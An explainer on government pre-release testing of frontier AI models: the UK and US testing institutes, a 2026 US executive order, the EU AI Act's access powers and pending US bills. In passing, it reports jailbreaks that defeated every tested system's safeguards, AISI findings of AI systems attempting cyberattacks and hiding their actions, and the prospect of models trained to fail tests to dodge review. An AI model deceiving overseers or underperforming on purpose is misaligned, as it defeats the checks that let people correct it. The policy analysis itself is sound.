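# Government Access to Frontier AI Models for Testing Before Release

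## What government access to unreleased AI models is

Government access to unreleased AI models means that an AI developer lets a public body test a new model before customers or the public can use it. The tests mainly assess how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and how well the developer's protections against such misuse hold up. This work is usually called pre-deployment testing, and the rules and practices around it form an access arrangement.

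The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a government spokesperson in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of those evaluations were on models that were still unreleased. Developers in both countries take part voluntarily. The European Union's regulator has a legal power to demand access, but that power is not specific to the period before release.

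### What the testers are testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks competently. For example, the same model can draft letters and search software for security holes, so testers can't work out its dangerous abilities from what it is sold for.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well at its tasks. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it or train it further. Some developers publish their weights, while others guard them closely. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Evaluators receive one checkpoint, and if the developer continues training after handing it over, the public gets a somewhat different model from the one the government examined.

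A model's safeguards are protections meant to make it behave as its developer intends. Training can teach the model to refuse certain requests, separate filters can screen its inputs and outputs, and the company can suspend the accounts of users who appear to be misusing it. Safeguards complicate testing because when a model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed for this reason.

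An evaluator can test a model without holding its weights by using an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model on the developer's computers and receive its answers. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code", which is the human-written program text as distinct from the weights.

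### Evaluations, red-teaming and audits

These three words describe different work, though people use them loosely. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. AISI, for instance, gives models cybersecurity tasks of graded difficulty. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Other evaluations test whether novices get further with a potentially harmful task when they use a model.

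In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards as an adversary would, and report any way through they find and how much effort it took. AISI's red-teamers looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one grew from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, but they still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a hole, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that they are sound, since a more patient attacker might have succeeded.

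An audit checks a developer against a standard or its own claims, and may cover documents and procedures as well as the model. In a voluntary accord with the White House in autumn 2026, American AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems function as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The EU's power under Article 92 covers both kinds of work, because the regulator may evaluate a model either to check a company's compliance with the law or to investigate a large-scale risk.

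Before a release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI mostly evaluate and red-team the model, which does not amount to approving it. AISI says its tests are not "government safety certificates", and it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

### Why a government would run its own tests

A government can test any model after release, as a customer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of the US Congress, did so in spring 2026 without telling the developers. Its investigators randomly assigned two of four popular chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid, and got past the safeguards of all four. Each gave usable information within 12 hours of testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that so few trials could not support statistical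 conclusions or a ranking of the products.

The GAO published its report on 18 November, months after the tests. OpenAI responded that the investigators had used an older version of ChatGPT and that its safeguards had since improved, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). In the meantime, anyone with bad intentions had been able to use that older version. Testing before release aims to find weak safeguards before the public can use a model.

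One reason for a government to do the testing is independence from the developer. A developer that tests its own model has a financial stake in the result, whereas AISI's researchers work away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). But a tester needs other kinds of independence too, and a public body faces its own pressures. Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House, and critics fear that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding.

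Another reason for government testing is access to secret knowledge, which is probably the advantage that a private tester would find hardest to match. A developer can check whether its model writes working attack code, but it is poorly placed to judge whether that code would defeat the defences of a classified military network, or whether an answer about chemistry supplies the step that a hostile weapons programme lacks. The people who know are often not allowed to tell a company. CAISI's agreements with developers therefore support testing in classified environments, and NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part.

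Access before release also gives governments time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the American review window is meant to give agencies time to probe models for offensive and defensive cyber uses before the public has them. If a new model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, defenders can fix some of those flaws before it is released. Ministers need time too, and testing informs policy even when it changes nothing about a particular release. In November 2026 AISI warned the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will suffice for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham cited the letter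 when he called for an international agreement.

### The case against

Developers know their systems best because they chose the training data, followed the model's development and can inspect its internals at length, while an outside team gets brief access late in the process. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in 2023, critics argued that it risked slowing innovation or duplicating the companies' own work, as Eastern Eye recalled in 2026. The outlet responded that AISI's recent tests had uncovered AI systems attempting cyberattacks, creating fake identities and hiding their actions, all without instructions to do so. These findings are decent evidence that a second set of testers can find useful information, but they don't show whether the developers' own tests would have caught the same behaviour.

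The other main objection is that government access could delay releases. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), told developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Rivals release models within weeks of each other, so a delay of up to 30 days can put a developer behind, and opponents say it would also set the country back. On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump put off signing an order on government access because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version twelve days later. The lobbying firm BGR Group, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), expected some disagreement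 over the 30-day period but called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

Testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems that hold sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for malicious actors.

Not all of the industry is hostile, however. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The two main objections also conflict to some extent. Testers who know too little about a model need more time with it and a closer look, which makes testing slower and more intrusive.

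### The bodies and their history

The most important public bodies include CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department and is the US government's main point of contact for AI companies that want their models tested. It leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, handles classified evaluations. Since June 2026, its director has been responsible for deciding which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough for special treatment. AISI, a research organisation inside the British government, receives models under voluntary agreements.

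The EU AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, has been able to demand access to a model and impose fines since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission nonetheless describes talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The Office has the strongest legal powers of the bodies covered here, but its work is the least tied to release dates.

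The UK founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed body of its kind, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025). A US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order that President Joe Biden signed that autumn. In August 2024 it reached the first American agreements for access to major new models before and after release, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

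Both institutes changed direction in 2025 but continued testing. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute, which the responsible minister, Kyle (2025), said better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. In June the American institute became CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" and gave the centre the further tasks of assessing adversaries' AI and resisting burdensome foreign regulation.

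On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with the updated OpenAI and Anthropic deals, these covered all five major American developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In Britain, a reorganisation after Burnham took office in July moved AISI from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

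In late September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and by mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most documents about its testing use the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* repeats the center's 2025 mission almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI".

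### The parts of an access arrangement

Every access arrangement has eight parts. The legal basis for the government's access can be an agreement with the company, a framework under an executive order, or a statute enforced by fines. The trigger is the criterion that decides whether a model is tested. Depth of access ranges from black-box, where evaluators see only the model's outputs, through grey-box, where they see some of its internal values, to white-box, where they can inspect and modify its internals. The testing window is the time evaluators have before the planned release.

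Protection means preventing theft of the model's weights and the company's secrets, and preventing a model under test from doing harm outside the test. The use of results covers who learns of the findings and what may follow, such as repairing a safeguard or delaying the release. Capacity is the staff, money and computing power needed for testing, without which even a long access period is wasted. The last part is revision, the means of changing the other seven as models improve. NIST says it drafted its 2026 agreements with the flexibility to respond rapidly to advances in AI. Executive Order 14409 requires officials to maintain, as well as develop, a classified process for setting the threshold for covered frontier models, the ones that qualify for early government access.

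## Agreements, orders and laws that provide access

The United States bases access on agreements with developers and, since June 2026, on a voluntary framework under an executive order. Britain relies on agreements alone, while the EU has a statute. These differences matter most when a developer refuses to take part or a new government loses interest.

### Negotiated agreements

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding. According to NIST's announcement, they provided for access to major new models and for joint research on measuring capabilities and reducing risks. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

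It is hard to judge how firm these promises were, because NIST did not publish the agreements with its announcement. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do without creating legally enforceable duties, and NIST announced no penalty for withholding a model. It also did not explain who decides whether a model is "major" or how either side can withdraw. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

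NIST had presented the agreements as building on Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump rescinded when he returned to office on 20 January 2025. CAISI kept the two agreements but renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST identifies these priorities as the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy.

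The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have much the same core as the 2024 ones: evaluation before release, assessment after release, and research. The clearest addition is support for testing in classified environments. NIST also now wants the agreements to inform the government about international competition in AI as well as about risks. Experts from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. NIST describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary, so a developer apparently has no duty to act on an unwelcome finding.

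CAISI's position is not very secure either. Congress has never formally authorised the centre (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The executive branch created it, and a Commerce Secretary has already renamed it and changed its mission without new legislation. The agreements therefore last only as long as both the companies and the administration want them to.

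AISI also relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. The British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but they are broad statements of cooperation and not legally binding. The detailed terms on which AISI receives particular models are not public. No British statute obliges a developer to give AISI a model, though a company that refused might damage its relations with the government.

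### What Executive Order 14409 offers developers

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on a private company only where the law gives the president that power. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require developers to report the results of their safety tests. Trump's order invokes no such statute and imposes no duty on developers.

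Section 3 instead gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It put three people in charge: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary) acting through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. The order neither mentions nor replaces CAISI's agreements, so a developer can take part in both arrangements.

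The framework is meant to let developers do three things. First, they can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. They can't determine this themselves because the threshold is classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, whose classification criteria are public. Second, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The text does not require them to do so after asking about a model's status. Third, they can work with the government to choose trusted partners, which get early access to the model to make critical infrastructure more secure.

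In return, the White House promised "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and limits on how officials may use and disclose what they receive. The order leaves the details to the unpublished framework. By its terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue for breach of the order and would need to rely on a separate agreement or another law. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

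Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licensing system, but they keep any powers they hold under other laws. That same month, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

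Any later president can revoke the order, just as Trump revoked Biden's. Congress could also weaken the scheme by withholding money, because the order makes its implementation subject to available funding.

### When the 30 days run

Published accounts disagree about which release the 30 days precede. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes access 30 days before public release, while Roll Call (2026) and the Congressional Research Service describe access 30 days before release to trusted partners.

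The order's text supports the second reading. The government may have access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order's text, the government could have access from 30 January, about two months before the public. If the 30 days were instead counted back from public release, access would begin on 2 March, the day after the banks and utilities got the model, so officials could not examine it before choosing who should have it early.

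The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offers three days meets the order's terms. The order does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases straight to the public, though officials may have addressed this case in the unpublished framework.

EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft of the order asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 90 days before public release, and that industry representatives objected that this would slow their products. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also describes the 90-day submission as voluntary, but The Next Web reported that the draft's review was mandatory and came with formal authority to evaluate models. The voluntary version seems more likely because two accounts agree on it. If The Next Web is right, the industry won a change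 from mandatory to voluntary review as well as a shorter wait.

On 21 May, Trump put off signing the broader version of his executive order on AI cyber threats, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The cut from 90 days to 30 may shorten the government's access before public release by less than two months. If EDUCAUSE describes the draft correctly, the 90 days were counted back from public release, while the final 30 are counted back from the earlier release to partners. With a month-long partner stage, as in the example above, the government would lose about one month of access before public release.

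### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act directly binds any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Articles 91 to 93 give the European Commission a series of increasingly forceful powers, which it exercises largely through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If these are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is a danger from the most capable models that is large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request for access must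 state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses access, withholds information or ignores a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can be fined for refusing access even if nobody shows that the model is dangerous. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

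Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Article 92 does not itself require the Commission to announce a request for access, so an evaluation could begin without the public knowing.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to testing before release. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree, with some exceptions, to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access to test those models. They also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. The Code does not define adequate access as a fixed number of days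 or level of visibility into the model. Developers find the evaluators themselves, so the Code does not guarantee that the AI Office can run its own tests before each release.

Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does so. The Commission can also still demand access to Meta's models. In the United States, a company that turns down an agreement with CAISI has no comparable duty.

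### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to let the government test frontier models before release. An earlier proposal, a Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. Current proposals differ on whether the government should examine models itself or license private firms to check developers.

The American AI Security Act would create the most direct duty to provide access. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could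 enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from an endless review, but it also means that an overloaded agency would let models through by default. The bill is before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

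Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a National AI Charter Act that would go further. It would require AI companies to hold federal charters, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems to undergo testing in isolated government facilities before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes the proposal as a framework, so it is at an earlier stage than Gottheimer's bill.

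The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) takes a gentler approach to government testing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June. It would give CAISI a basis in statute and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. CAISI would evaluate AI systems, but the draft gives it no power to demand an unreleased model. Instead, CAISI would rely on public or "voluntarily provided" information and audit reports. It would need a company's consent to publish what that company gave it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerned. The section would expire after three years.

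The draft's compulsory part was a system of private audits. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that CAISI licenses, to check their compliance and judge whether they were managing catastrophic risk adequately. The draft defines this assessment as a review of a developer's risk framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, which might involve testing the model but doesn't have to. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compared the audits to "an independent crash test", which overstates how much testing the draft requires.

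The sponsors then divided the package. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The FRONTIER Act would provide access mainly to private verifiers, by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes verifiers' access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, but not a programme of testing by the government itself. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, including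 its use inside the company.

On 19 November Trahan outlined changes that would expand independent verification, let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The changes would also preserve stronger state laws, whereas the original bill would have barred states from adding obligations in several areas. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

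Anthropic has its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October after the company circulated it privately. It would require developers to test their models and have private bodies registered with the Commerce Department evaluate them. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

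This last provision drew much of the criticism. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That seems right about other agencies' powers, since the government halted Anthropic's models in June without the procedure that the draft would require. But the FRONTIER Act would also close off other routes, because its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the order at a hearing afterward, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before the model stopped.

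CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

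Few of these proposals are likely to become law in their present form. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is already drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But they will have only 56 seats in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds.

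### Should access be voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary access has the advantage of speed. The United States had its first agreements within ten months of Biden's order. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. By then, CAISI and its predecessor had completed dozens of evaluations.

Supporters of voluntary access also expect companies to be more open with a government that is not looking for violations. Developers give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, which is some evidence for this. A company that feared a fine might provide the minimum and have its lawyers check every answer. The Great American AI Act's limits on the use of information seem designed to preserve this openness, but they could also prevent a regulator from acting on a danger that the company itself had disclosed.

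Agreements are also easier to change than statutes. The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Statutes can be drafted to avoid this problem, as the AI Act does by letting the Commission adjust its computing threshold as technology changes.

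The best argument for a legal duty to provide access is that, without one, a company can refuse. Developers with a worrying model, or in a hurry to catch a rival, have the most reason to do so. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in the American scheme if major developers decline to take part. The agreements that CAISI had announced by May 2026 cover five leading American developers, which makes this less of a problem for now. But Meta is not among them, and the agreements do not bind newcomers and may not stop a current participant from leaving.

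A duty would also treat competitors more equally. If one company waits 30 days for the government and its rival doesn't, the company that waits is at a disadvantage. Gottheimer's bill would make every developer of a covered model wait. But even a compulsory system can leave some developers out. The FRONTIER Act would require continuing outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a company below either threshold would be exempt even if its model were equally capable.

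Gottheimer also argues that the government should conduct reviews itself, because private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. This counts against relying on private verifiers alone, as the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft largely do. It is a weaker argument for making access compulsory, because CAISI's voluntary agreements already support classified testing.

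The risk of political change is a weaker argument for a legal duty than it first appears. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. But the agreements signed under it survived a change of president, probably because both the companies and the new administration still found them useful. The Great American AI Act would have put CAISI in law for only three years before Congress had to renew it. A statute's main advantage is that companies can't abandon testing when it becomes inconvenient, though an administration that has lost interest can still leave its power to test unused.

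## Deciding which models are tested

Governments can't test every model, so an access arrangement needs a trigger that determines which ones are tested. The trigger can depend on how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do, or how its developer plans to release it. The EU, and American bills such as the FRONTIER Act, start from computing power, while Executive Order 14409 starts from capability. The unpublished framework that followed the order reportedly adds a release condition that excludes every model whose weights are public.

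### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and N is the number of active parameters (the numbers in the model's weights that it uses for each token). Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the 6.

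If a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, training takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. This is above the 10^25 threshold beyond which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's 2023 order and the FRONTIER Act.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) explains that compute is an appealing trigger because developers can measure it and know it before training starts, and because it is tied to expensive hardware. Developers calculate it themselves. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

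However, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for the model above to a third, the total falls to 8 × 10^24, which puts the model below both thresholds even though it is no less dangerous. A regulator could lower a threshold, but it would then cover weaker models that other developers had trained less efficiently. Developers can also gain capability with a fraction of the original compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

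Reinforcement learning weakens the measure further because it can add a lot of skill for relatively little compute. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. If the developer of the efficient model spent another 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning for hacking, the total would be 9 × 10^24, still under the EU's threshold. Applying 6ND to the original training data would leave out this extra compute. The AI Act includes it by counting cumulative training compute, but an operation spent on practising attacks may still add far more danger than one spent on ordinary text.

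Computation used to run a model doesn't count as training. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations to process a token, so 100 million tokens take about 4 × 10^19, or 1/600,000 of the compute used to train it in the first example. AISI and CAISI set a limit of 100 million tokens in one of their simulated cyberattacks. A model that can use that many tokens to plan and retry may complete an attack that it would fail if it had to answer briefly.

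De Mooy concludes that compute is "a screen, not a definition of risk". The AI Act partly treats it that way, because the developer of a model above the compute threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

### The classified cyber benchmark

Executive Order 14409 instead relies on classified tests of cyber capability. The director of the NSA determines the threshold for covered frontier models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the War Department. The think tank IAPS points out that the order does not list the factors that will inform the threshold.

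A direct test of capability avoids the efficiency problem because it doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used to train the model. But this test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the designation, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

A capability trigger is also somewhat circular, since somebody has to test a model to find out whether the government should test it. The order lets developers ask about models still under development, which suggests a first screening followed by fuller access. It does not specify what developers must provide for the screening or how quickly officials must answer. A model below the threshold midway through training could also cross it before release.

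Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The text of the order supports him, since the NSA decides which models get the label and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". But the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model that the developer hasn't shared, so a developer that doesn't join may not get the label until its model is already on sale.

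The framework that officials showed companies in August seems to use a looser definition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed-source models that are state of the art and could endanger national security, but it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It isn't clear how this definition fits with the order's cyber threshold.

"State of the art" is a relative standard, like "frontier", which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls a "moving relative benchmark". A relative standard rises with the technology, so nobody has to keep revising a number. But it can exempt a model as dangerous as last year's leading model because better ones now exist. If the threshold is fixed instead, more models cross it as the field improves, and the evaluators' workload grows.

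The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In mid-October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) still listed the framework's coverage among the things the public did not know.

### Secrecy and predictability

The best argument for secret tests is that developers can't train for them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because the two tests measure different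 skills, but exposure to public test material could also explain some of the difference.

Developers usually want high scores, but they have a reason to want low ones if a high score triggers a review. A company that knew the tests could train its model to fail them and avoid the 30-day review, while the model kept most of its underlying ability. A published benchmark would also help attackers. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that keeping the benchmark classified stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

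Secrecy about the threshold mainly hurts developers who aren't told what it is, because they can't easily plan a release date without knowing whether it covers their models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria, and that a foreign developer may raise concerns in its home country if it submits a model to an American intelligence agency.

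Only a handful of companies attended when officials presented the framework, according to a source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. Hickok notes that outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the threshold consistently.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities, so the tests could stay secret, and they take no money from the developers. But they work under Defense Department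 contracts, which makes them more independent of the companies than of the government.

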